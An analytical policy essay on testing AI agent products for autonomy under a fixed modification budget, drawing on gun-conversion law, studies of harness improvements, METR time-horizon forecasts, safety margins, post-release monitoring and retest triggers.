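One way to make "modest" measurable is to set a modification budget *c*, the time, money and skill that a tester may spend changing the product before measuring it. Let F(c) be the highest autonomy that testers can reach within that budget:

F(c) = the highest A(M, h, b) over all harnesses h and computing budgets b that cost at most c to reach from the shipped product

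The product passes if F(c) < T at the budget set in the rule. When c is zero, the test is the same as the shipped-product test, except that testers may also change any setting that a user can change for free. F never falls as c rises, because testers with a larger budget can leave the extra money unspent.

Suppose that an engineer costs $1,000 a day, and that Docket's developer also sells access to the model through an API.

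| Work done on Docket | Total cost | Time horizon | Result against 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3 hours | Pass |
| An engineer puts the model in a plain loop | $1,000 (one day) | 6 hours | Pass |
| The engineer adapts the best public harness | $5,000 (one week) | 9 hours | Fail |
| An automated search improves that harness | $40,000 | 11 hours | Fail |

The last row assumes 1,750 attempts at $20 each, about as many as Lin and colleagues made in their search. Docket passes if the rule sets a budget of one day and fails if it sets a week. The table doesn't show whether Docket would pass with a budget of three days, so someone would have to test it with that budget to find out.

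An evaluator could also report Docket's *conversion cost*, the least anyone has to spend to bring it up to 8 hours. The table shows that this is at most $5,000. Publishing the figure would be useful because it doesn't depend on any one regulator's chosen budget. Countries with budgets of $2,000 and $10,000 could both use it, although the first might need a more precise estimate.

The budget also changes the developer's incentives. In the earlier example, Docket's developer gave up 15 units of revenue by using a weak harness to avoid 40 units in licensing and other costs. If the budget is a week, the developer owes the 40 units anyway, so the weak harness just loses it money. Weakening the product still pays if the weakness takes more than c to undo. That is a much better incentive, because a restriction that a competent tester can't undo in a week will probably stop many customers too.

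The test works only if testers have at least the access that customers will have. Otherwise, a developer could leave a setting out of the documentation, and customers would find it a month after the test. Giving testers the harness's source code would mostly prevent this. If the developer sold no API access, testers wouldn't get any either. They could script the approvals or restart sessions automatically, but they couldn't put the model in a plain loop, so F(c) would rise more slowly. The developer would therefore get credit for keeping the API closed, without a separate rule about APIs.

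### Guns that buyers can "readily" convert

For decades, American regulators and courts have had to decide how much work an unfinished gun can still need and count as a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that will fire, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire. Commercial makers and dealers need a federal licence and must check buyers' backgrounds and keep sales records. Makers must also add serial numbers. Some companies began selling kits of parts that buyers finish at home, and argued that a kit was not a firearm.

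In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that covers kits a buyer can readily complete. The regulation, 27 CFR 478.11, defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", but not necessarily as quick or easy as possible. It lists eight relevant factors, each of which has some counterpart in software.

| Factor | What the gun regulation considers | Counterpart for an AI product |
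|---|---|---|
| Time | How long it takes to finish | Hours until the modified agent runs |
| Ease | How difficult it is | Changing a setting, or writing a harness |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skills it takes | An ordinary user, a programmer or a specialist |
| Equipment | What tools it takes | A laptop, or machines that can run a very large model |
| Parts availability | Whether it needs more parts, and how easily people can get them | Public harnesses, tools and training data |
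| Expense | How much it costs | Wages and computing |
| Scope | How much of the object has to change | A prompt, the harness or the model itself |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would damage the object or make it malfunction | Whether the modified agent still works reliably |

Gun makers and others challenged the rule before it took effect, arguing that the 1968 Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their challenge 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion focuses on one kit, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

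The Court decided whether 21 minutes was quick enough by comparing the kit with a starter gun, which the Act expressly counts as a weapon. Starter guns normally fire blanks, but someone with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour, using a power tool from a hardware store. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so the buyer could "readily" convert it too.

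The ATF test showed that the kit could be converted in 21 minutes or less, and the difficulty of converting a starter gun set the limit. An AI rule could likewise name a reference modification, such as putting a model in a particular public loop, and treat anything no harder as modest. Testers might find that easier to apply than a limit set as a sum of money.

The decision also covers unfinished frames. A frame is the part of a gun that houses the firing mechanism. Polymer80's frame differed from a complete one mainly by a few plastic tabs, which a novice could remove within minutes. Some holes also needed drilling. The tabs resemble Docket's pauses fairly closely, since both keep a product out of a legal category and are easy to remove.

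The Court did not decide how much work a kit can require and still be covered by the Act. The challengers had argued that the Act covers no kits, so one kit that it clearly covers was enough to defeat their argument. Gorsuch compares the harder cases to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Some kits may be so incomplete or so awkward to assemble that the Act doesn't cover them, and the Court left those for later cases.

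#### The complaint about vagueness

In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled against the same regulation on constitutional grounds that the Supreme Court had not considered. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), he held that it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague to satisfy due process. The order protects one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and the members of a gun-rights group, for some of the manufacturer's products.

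The vagueness ruling is the part relevant to AI. O'Connor objected that the eight factors don't establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, which leaves people guessing and gives the agency too much discretion, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains. The list of factors isn't exhaustive and has no firm threshold for weighing one against another. O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition", according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

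Much of the law supports the other side. ATF responded to similar complaints when it issued the rule. It said that the older federal definition of a machine gun also uses "readily," to cover guns that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and that courts have repeatedly upheld the term there. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14 et al.*, a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Moore, let the government keep a rifle as an unregistered machine gun. The owner had argued that the government failed to show that the rifle was designed to fire automatically or that anyone could readily restore it to do so.

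An AI rule that specified only "modest modification" would draw the same complaint as the gun rule. Publishing a budget of, say, five engineer-days and $5,000 would largely address it, because a developer could run the test before release and get a rough idea of whether its product would pass. A precise budget is also easier to design around, but to do that a developer would have to make the product take more time or money to convert, which is what the regulator wants.

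Machine-gun law also has a test that doesn't measure the time or cost of modification. ATF ruled that the KG-9 pistol was *designed* to fire automatically because its features made that possible after "simple modification or elimination of existing component parts". Deleting an AI agent's approval prompt would likewise eliminate a part. But almost every agent has the same basic loop, so a regulator using this test could describe nearly all of them as designed for autonomy. A budget for the time or cost of modification distinguishes among these agents.

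#### Where software differs

Unlike a gun kit, which every buyer has to assemble, a better harness can be copied for almost nothing once somebody has written it. If one customer spends $5,000 adapting a harness to Docket's model and 1,000 others download it, the work has cost $5 per user. The conversion cost is therefore what the first person spends, and a regulator should usually expect later users to spend far less.

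A person who drills a frame badly may ruin it, which is why the gun regulation lists feasibility as a factor. Someone who breaks a harness can restore an earlier copy, so a failed modification wastes only time and computing. This makes trial and error much more attractive, which is one reason automated search works.

Software is also harder to make permanently safe. Under the gun regulation, an owner can make most firearms permanently inoperable by welding the chamber closed and the barrel to the frame. No safeguard in a harness is as permanent as a weld if customers can replace the harness. Removing abilities from the model itself is closer to permanent, although users of open weights may be able to train them back in.

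Finally, gun law treats a frame sold separately as a firearm, but not a separate trigger or barrel, presumably because the frame has a special role in building a gun. If the model has the same role in an AI agent, this is an argument for regulating the sale of API access and weights but not most harness makers. The comparison is imperfect because a frame contributes little to how well a gun shoots, whereas an agent's performance depends mostly on its model.

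### Who sets the budget

A developer that could set its own limit on modification effort would set it just below the effort needed to make the product autonomous. Docket's developer, for instance, would argue that one day of work is "modest" and a week is excessive. Aguirre's proposal to have company groups write the standards carries some risk of this, though the nonprofits and agencies would presumably object. Letting each evaluator set the limit isn't much better, because developers would prefer whichever evaluator put in the least effort.

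The remaining candidate is the regulator, who could publish one budget for a whole class of products before testing starts. Existing practice offers little guidance on how large that budget should be. METR's examples range from a workday to a month.

A more principled approach is to estimate what an ordinary customer would gladly pay. Suppose that each 8-hour task an agent completes saves a company $1,000. If β is 1 in the earlier curve, raising the time horizon from 3 hours to 9 increases the success rate on these tasks from 27% to 53%. That is worth about $257 per task, so the company would recover the cost of the $5,000 week after 20 tasks. Going from 9 hours to 11 adds only 5 percentage points, or about $50 per task, so recovering the cost of the $35,000 search would take about 700 tasks.

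On these figures, many businesses would spend the week and only large ones would run the search. A test that allowed one day of modification would miss what ordinary customers are likely to do. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and checking its work, and it assumes that customers want money. A regulator worried about a determined criminal or a hostile government would need to test with a much larger budget.

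The rule should describe the tester as well as limit spending, because a specialist gets much more done in five days than a novice. The tester might be a professional programmer with no inside knowledge of the product. ATF's test of the pistol kit was convincing partly because the tester had never seen the kit before.

The rule also has to limit the computing budget b. Writing software that runs three copies of Docket might take an afternoon, and by the earlier arithmetic, three independent attempts would have a time horizon of 11.5 hours if the software could always recognise a success. The modification costs little, but it triples the running cost of every task. If the rule limited only c, testers could use hundreds of copies and fail almost any product.

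### What counts as a modification

Tests should include further training whenever customers can do it, and count it against the budget at the price customers would pay. The definition of F(c) must then cover every model M′ that testers can train from M within the budget, as well as every harness. Excluding training would make little sense for an open-weight model, because users may be able to undo its trained safeguards very cheaply. If a model is available only through an API that doesn't offer training, the testers can't train it either.

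If a tester spends only $5,000 on further training, the result still mostly describes the product, because the product must already have been close to having any autonomy that appears after so little training. With a large enough budget, the result might no longer describe the product, since the tester could train a new model from scratch and measure that. The gun regulation's "scope" factor reflects a similar concern.

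Testers should count what a public harness costs a customer to use rather than what it cost to build, because the purpose is to learn what customers can do. A harness may have taken a year to write, but a customer can download it in a minute. For Docket, the $5,000 in the table is therefore the price of adapting the public harness to Docket's model and excludes the wages of the people who wrote the harness. Testers should count a commercial harness at its subscription price.

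This makes a product's result depend on other people's work. If a volunteer published a ready-made adapter for Docket's model, the cost of reaching 9 hours might fall from $5,000 to almost nothing, and a product that had passed with a one-day budget would fail. The regulator should still count the adapter, because customers could now build 9-hour agents in a minute. But the developer would have changed nothing, and it could fairly complain if it had no notice. Developers should know which public harnesses the testers will use, so the rule could fix the list on a stated date.

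A developer might also forbid modifications in its terms of service, but the ban alone shouldn't reduce F(c), because the customers who most want a stronger agent may be the ones who ignore it. If the developer can show that it catches most forbidden harnesses within hours, the testers could reasonably count the expected loss of accounts as part of the cost.

### Teams that fail

F(c) is the best result that anyone could reach within the budget, but testers see only the best result that they reached themselves. If a team spends its week on Docket and gets to 6 hours, F is at least 6 hours but could still be 9. Only a success is conclusive, apart from measurement error, as it was with the 21-minute pistol.

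Using several teams helps. If each has an independent chance p of finding a modification that crosses the limit, the chance that all k teams miss it is

(1 − p)^k

When p is 50%, five teams bring this down to 3%. When p is 20%, it takes 14 teams to get below 5%. Real teams will do worse because they read the same papers and start from the same public harnesses. Two teams with different backgrounds are probably more useful than four from the same laboratory. The rule should also fix the number of teams, since otherwise a developer examined by ten teams would face a stricter test than one examined by two.

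Three failures in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if each team had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about 5% of the time. A certificate should therefore state that three teams with a given budget did not get beyond 6 hours, not that 6 hours is the most Docket's model can do.

The evaluator can learn more from a failure by checking how good the team is. One way is to include a second product for which the evaluator already knows a modification that works. If the team doesn't find that modification, the evaluator can conclude little from its failure with Docket. The evaluator can also check the logs, because a failure is more reassuring if the team's scores stopped improving on the second day than if they were still rising when the money ran out.

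Even many good test teams can't reproduce everything a large number of customers will try. Suppose a customer who spends a week on the problem has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way past 8 hours. Three test teams with the same chance would find one about 1.5% of the time. If 1,000 customers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. That customer may then publish the result. The budget limits what each person spends, but the public's combined spending can be thousands of times larger.

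### Whether the test becomes a capability test

The most serious objection to this approach is that it converges on a test of the model's best performance. When c is zero, the evaluator measures the product. As c grows, the product's own harness matters less, and F(c) approaches the most that anyone can get out of the model. Suppose Docket has a time horizon of 3 hours, and a rival product that runs the same model in a plain loop has one of 6 hours. After a day's modification, Docket might reach 6 hours and the rival 7, and after a week both would reach 9. A developer who had deliberately built a more restrained product would then get no credit for it.

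Testing the product after modification conflicts with the premise behind Feng and colleagues' certificate, that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. If testers remove the user's role before measuring autonomy, the developer's choice has no effect on the result. Developers might then drop approval requests that annoy customers, and people who would never have modified the product would lose some protection.

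Part of this objection is weaker against Docket's rule than it seems. A time-horizon test gives no credit for approval requests even when c is zero. The budget removes credit for a harness that is worse at completing tasks, and few people would call such a harness honest safety design. The objection is much stronger against a budget combined with the five-level scale, where ten minutes of scripting could turn an L4 agent into an L5 one.

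A defender of the budget can also reply that c need not grow. At a fixed c, a restriction counts if removing it costs more than c. Docket's pauses would fail that test, while a closed API or the model's lack of some ability might pass it. This way of giving credit seems roughly right if the purpose is to limit what people can build. If the purpose is to protect ordinary users from accidents, the pauses deserve credit too, and a regulator could give it by attaching some duties to F(0) and others to F(c).

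#### When building a harness gets cheaper

That reply depends on the budget buying about the same amount of modification every year, and it probably won't. If the cost of every modification falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a budget of c buys what used to cost c × g^t:

F_t(c) = F_0(c × g^t)

Suppose the rule allows $1,000 of modification, which gets Docket's model to 6 hours today. If costs halve every year, the $5,000 modification comes within the budget after about two years and four months, and Docket fails. If costs fall tenfold a year, this takes a little over eight months. In both cases, the model and the product stay the same. Automated search, free public harnesses, and coding agents that can do some of the engineer's work all push costs down.

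Gun law went through a similar change, but more slowly. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that in 1968 the equipment, materials and designs for making a gun at home were too expensive for most individuals. 3D printing and stronger plastics changed that, and the wording of the Gun Control Act of 1968 covered products that Congress could hardly have imagined.

As building gets easier, it seems better for a regulator to leave the modification budget unchanged and accept that more products will fail, perhaps with a notice period for developers whose products have not changed. Cutting the budget to keep excluding the same modifications would let products keep passing and give developers a stable target. But if a customer can now do in an afternoon what used to take a week, the test would understate what customers can build.

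The middle position is therefore stable only if the cost of modification is stable. Restrictions in the harness will probably be the first to stop counting, because coding agents are making software cheaper to produce. Automated search may stay expensive for longer, since much of its cost comes from running the agent repeatedly on long tasks. Cheaper programming doesn't reduce that cost, although cheaper computing would. Restrictions that customers can't reach from outside, such as a closed API, don't depend on the price of writing a harness. For models available through an API or as weights, testing with a fixed modification budget may within a few years give nearly the same results as testing the model's best performance.

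## Margins, monitoring and retests after release

Suppose the best harness anyone could find on release day had taken Docket's model to 5 hours instead of 9, so that it passed every test fairly. A year later, the same model might reach 9 hours, because the developer has frozen only the model M in A(M, h, b). Someone may publish a better harness or a new tool, and falling prices may let customers afford a larger budget b. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered later can reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards.

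A larger budget doesn't always help much on its own, but it can help more with a new harness. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. *BOXBOX* (2026) gave agents four hours to make programs run faster. With a fixed harness, the average speedup rose only from 1.41 to 1.44 times in the last two hours. When the agent could rewrite its own harness as it worked, the speedup rose from 1.53 to 1.70, and the runs cost less. A harness that the researchers had optimised beforehand did worse than the fixed one, at 1.28. An evaluator who only searched for a better harness before the test would therefore have missed the gain from letting the agent rewrite its own.

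### What an unchanged model can gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early estimate of how much a model can improve after its main training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied at that stage, including tools, prompts, harnesses, extra training on small datasets and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

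One technique had a model propose 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model pick the best. This let a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the computing power used in the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much as before. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would.

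Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their techniques. They also found the measure unsuitable for many agents, because a model without a harness can't do the tasks at all. To size a safety margin, METR (2024) tried to measure the gains directly with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Eli and Joel attempted a forecast in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but said it contained a lot of guesswork.

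Newer studies differ on how much a better harness can still raise scores. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a harness that an automated search developed with GPT-5.4. Without further changes, it raised the score of every other model tested on three benchmarks of business work, by 10.7 to 46.3 points. *MemoHarness* (2026) started from OpenAI's Codex and raised its score on Terminal-Bench from 72.2% to 80.6%, though the scores suggest a test set of about 36 tasks, in which case the gain was three tasks. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports no gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 70.8% of tasks in the original harness and did no better in any of ten new harnesses.

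Stronger models may need less help. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues' search improved the small Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Claude Opus 4.6. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often gained more, partly because small ones struggled to learn to use tools. That pattern may have reversed since then, but Starace's result for Opus 4.7 is a counterexample to the reversal, so a regulator can't assume that a strong model has little left to gain.

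### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin requires the product to score well below the limit. With a margin of m, the product passes if

A(M, h₀, b₀) < T / m

To set m from published results, one has to turn percentage points into a ratio of time horizons. In the curve given earlier, the odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^β. If a new harness raises the success rate from p₁ to p₂ on the same tasks, the horizon grows by a factor of

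[ (p₂ / (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ]^(1/β)

The table applies this with β = 1, treating all the tasks in a benchmark as equally long.

| Source | Comparison | Success rate | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task-CoEvolve* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, original harness and best of ten new ones | 70.8% → 70.8% | 1.0 |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.5, EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37.8% → 48.5% | 1.5 |
| *MemoHarness* | Codex before and after search, Terminal-Bench | 72.2% → 80.6% | 1.6 |
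| Lee and colleagues | Opus 4.6, Claude Code and Terminus-KIRA | 58.0% → 74.7% | 2.1 |
| *MemoHarness* | Codex before and after search, FinanceAgent | 60.0% → 76.7% | 2.2 |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.5, ITBench | 50.8% → 78.7% | 3.6 |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.5, AutomationBench | 59.6% → 84.9% | 3.8 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and under an hour when METR tested it in Codex, which directly gives a ratio of at least 2.7. The ratio is approximate because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks in both.

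The original Docket scores 3 hours as shipped and 9 in the best outside harness. If the regulator chose a margin of 2.1 based on programming, the highest passing score would be 3.8 hours and Docket would pass. With a margin of 3.8 based on office work, the highest passing score would be 2.1 hours and Docket would fail, as it would with any margin above 2.7. Docket does both kinds of work, and the regulator can't know in advance which figure applies.

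There are reasons to discount the larger figures. *Self-Harness* reports that GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on the AppWorld benchmark, a factor of 7 in the odds of success, but the search began with a minimal harness. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a search that greatly improved a general model, but the model initially scored worse than a program that gave the same answer every time. It also cites several studies in which the gains disappeared once the original agent had the same computing budget. But a customer may well start from a poor harness, and if Docket's harness is poor too, the larger figures are the relevant ones.

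A margin on the shipped product's score also doesn't remove the developer's incentive to weaken the product. The margin only lowers the limit, so a developer who would have weakened Docket to stay below 8 hours can weaken it further to stay below 2.1. It would be better to apply the margin to the highest score in a published set of strong harnesses, as in the test of the API. That score already includes the harness gap on release day, so the margin has to cover only what comes later. For example, a margin of 1.5 would lower the limit from 8 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a model whose highest score was 5 hours would pass.

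Almost nobody has measured later gains separately. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one, which suggests that a good harness doesn't always improve much in a year. A regulator could collect better evidence by keeping a few reference models and rerunning them every year in the best public harnesses.

The margin must also allow for measurement error. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, with the upper end 2.2 times the estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying all the allowances together assumes that every factor reaches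 its extreme at the same time. If a measurement error of 2.2 times and a later gain of 1.5 times are independent and equally unlikely extremes, taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms and converting back gives a combined margin of about 2.4, compared with 3.3 from multiplying them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest another form of margin, which is to accept a lower success rate as evidence of ability. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. On the curve with β = 1, an agent completes 10% of the tasks that are nine times as long as its time horizon. With a 10% threshold, Docket would count as able to do 27-hour tasks, which is equivalent to a margin of 9.

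The European code of practice requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. Samwald and colleagues want it to reflect capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people may get around. The developer proposes the margin and has to explain it to the AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how vague such explanations can be. It gives one company 25% for how it accounts for gains after training. The company had promised to test more often, or change its alert level, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate", but it didn't explain how large the buffer was.

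A margin burdens developers, including those whose models would never have crossed the limit. A model that always stayed at 6 hours would need a licence unnecessarily. But a margin works even when nobody reports anything. The only thing a developer would benefit from hiding is a better harness it has at the time of the test, since revealing it would raise the score. When METR asked about this, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify the assurance.

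### Forecasting the next model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also looked beyond the model it was testing. METR wanted to know whether anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of people. It made the forecast as follows:

1. It resampled its data many times, getting a different estimate of the model's time horizon and of OpenAI's past rate of progress each time.
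2. It projected each estimate forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had possessed a similar model for some time before release.
3. For each future date, it took the projection that exceeded 97.5% of the others.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. METR concluded that the risk was low. It thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real work than on its tasks. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. OpenAI also supplied confidential information about the assumptions, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

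A regulator could use a forecast like this to decide how long a certificate should cover a *series* of models. If Docket's developer replaced the model regularly and each new model kept pace with METR's upper projection, Docket would go from 3 hours to 15 in about half a year, which is more than any reasonable margin would cover.

METR's estimate of the trend has since become steeper. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The exact rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend is still more robust than the individual scores, since ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

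If a horizon doubles every D months, the time until it reaches the limit is

D × log₂(T / A)

With D = 3.6 months, a product that scores 3 hours would reach 8 in about five months, but only if its developer keeps installing the newest model. METR measures the trend across successive models, not on one model as its harness improves. The trend includes some harness progress, because METR chooses a harness for each model it tests, but it's impossible to tell from the trend how much. Using D = 3.6 to predict when an unchanged model would cross the limit would probably give a date that is far too early.

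### Watching customers' agents

Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can use a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and intervenes when necessary. Measure 3.5 of the European code requires developers to gather information about a model's capabilities and effects after release, to learn whether its risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include following software repositories, public forums and leaderboards, offering rewards for reports, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer that sells a product containing its own model must monitor the model there too.

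Docket's developer would look for customers' agents that do much longer tasks than Docket can. Some of this evidence is public, since people who build a good harness often publish its score. The rest is in the API traffic, which is hard to interpret. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, but it analysed API traffic one tool call at a time. This was because it didn't try to infer how thousands of customers had built their agents, so it couldn't reconstruct how single actions combined into longer work.

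A determined developer could probably learn more by matching each call to the next, since a simple harness sends the history of the task with every call. This gets harder when a harness summarises the history, divides the work among several copies of the model or uses a second company's model for some steps. A complete record would show how long an agent ran, but not how long a person would have needed or whether the result was any good. An agent that makes 2,000 calls may be doing a week's work or may be stuck. The developer can therefore use monitoring to choose which harnesses to test, but would still need to test them.

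When a developer releases open weights, it sees only downloads, modified versions that people publish, and public discussion. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can monitor the traffic, so a regulator who wanted API-style monitoring would have to require it of them.

The developer pays for most of this monitoring and has a reason to find little, since a 9-hour agent would mean a retest. Customers also have reasons to stay silent, because their harness may be a trade secret and reporting it could bring them under the rule. Harness makers do have a reason to report, since high scores attract users, but this also tempts them to exaggerate. Rivals of Docket's developer would be happy to report too. A regulator should probably take reports from both harness makers and rivals, and check the claims itself.

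The European code partly deals with the developer's reluctance by bringing in independent evaluators. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with that access could test the model in every new harness, and has little reason to hide a high score.

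### When to test again

A certificate that needs renewal whenever the product changes, as Feng and colleagues propose, misses changes made by other people. A fuller list of triggers would include these:

| Trigger | Who learns of it first | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The developer | A retest delays the launch |
| A new tool or larger budget in the product | The developer | The same, and the change may look minor |
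| A public harness that beats the shipped one by a set amount | The harness's author | Little, since a high score is good publicity |
| A serious incident | The customer or the victim | Liability and embarrassment |
| An expiry date | Everybody | None |

The European code covers most of these. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to think the safety argument no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power in use, new integrations, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

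For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. Docket's developer might argue that a frozen model hasn't changed, even though customers now have a much better harness. The other examples should rule out that argument because they include new integrations and better testing methods, but only if the developer acknowledges noticing them.

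Deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. The developer must send a first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A retest would take longer. An incident is also a poor trigger for a retest, because the harm has already happened.

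The gain set as the trigger for a public harness has to be larger than chance could easily produce. If a new harness multiplies a model's horizon by 1.5, the model's success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to 60%. Ten percentage points is a reasonable trigger when, as Liu and Han noted, repeated runs of one setup can differ by 6. But a regulator with a margin of only 1.5 would want to know about progress before it used up the whole margin. Halfway there on a logarithmic scale, the gain is only 5 points, which could easily be chance. A small margin therefore needs either many repeated runs or an early expiry date.

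Expiry is the simplest trigger because nobody has to report anything. The formula D × log₂(T / A) also gives the time until expiry, where D is now the time new harnesses take to double the horizon of an *old* model. If the best score on release day was 5 hours and D was 24 months, the model would take about 16 months to reach 8 hours. If D was 12 months, it would take about 8 months. The annual reruns of reference models would help to estimate D.

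Testing capacity limits how short the period between retests can be. According to METR, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, including checks for cheating and faulty tasks. That is manageable once or twice a year for each leading model, but not for every update to a product like Claude Code. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, so a limit much higher than Docket's would require new tasks. The developer would presumably pay for scheduled retests. If a third party's harness triggers an extra retest, it seems fairer for the regulator to pay for a quick check and charge the developer only if a full test is needed.

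### After a failed retest

If a closed model fails a test through the API, the regulator can quickly require a licence for API access, restrict it to vetted customers or suspend it, while leaving Docket on sale. Under the European code, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risk is no longer acceptable. Businesses built on the API would need some notice unless the danger was immediate, and the developer could offer them an older model in the meantime.

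If the weights are public, a regulator could tell the developer and the large download sites to stop distributing the model, and could require cloud companies that run it or businesses that use it in 9-hour agents to get a licence. The regulator couldn't control private copies. The retest would still be a warning for people who defend against misuse, and evidence for judging the next release.

The margin for an open model therefore has to last as long as people use the model. If new harnesses double an old model's horizon every two years, a closed model with a one-year certificate needs a margin of about 1.4, which puts the pass mark at 5 hours 40 minutes. An open model that people use for five years needs a margin of about 5.7, which lowers the pass mark to 1 hour 25 minutes.

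Developers of open models would object that this is far too strict. If the leading models keep improving tenfold a year, an open model that reaches 8 hours in its fifth year will be weak by comparison and may add very little danger. This is a good argument if the regulator fears what the most capable agents could do. It is weaker if an 8-hour agent is dangerous regardless of what other models can do, because anyone can run the open model, while the newer ones may be under licence.
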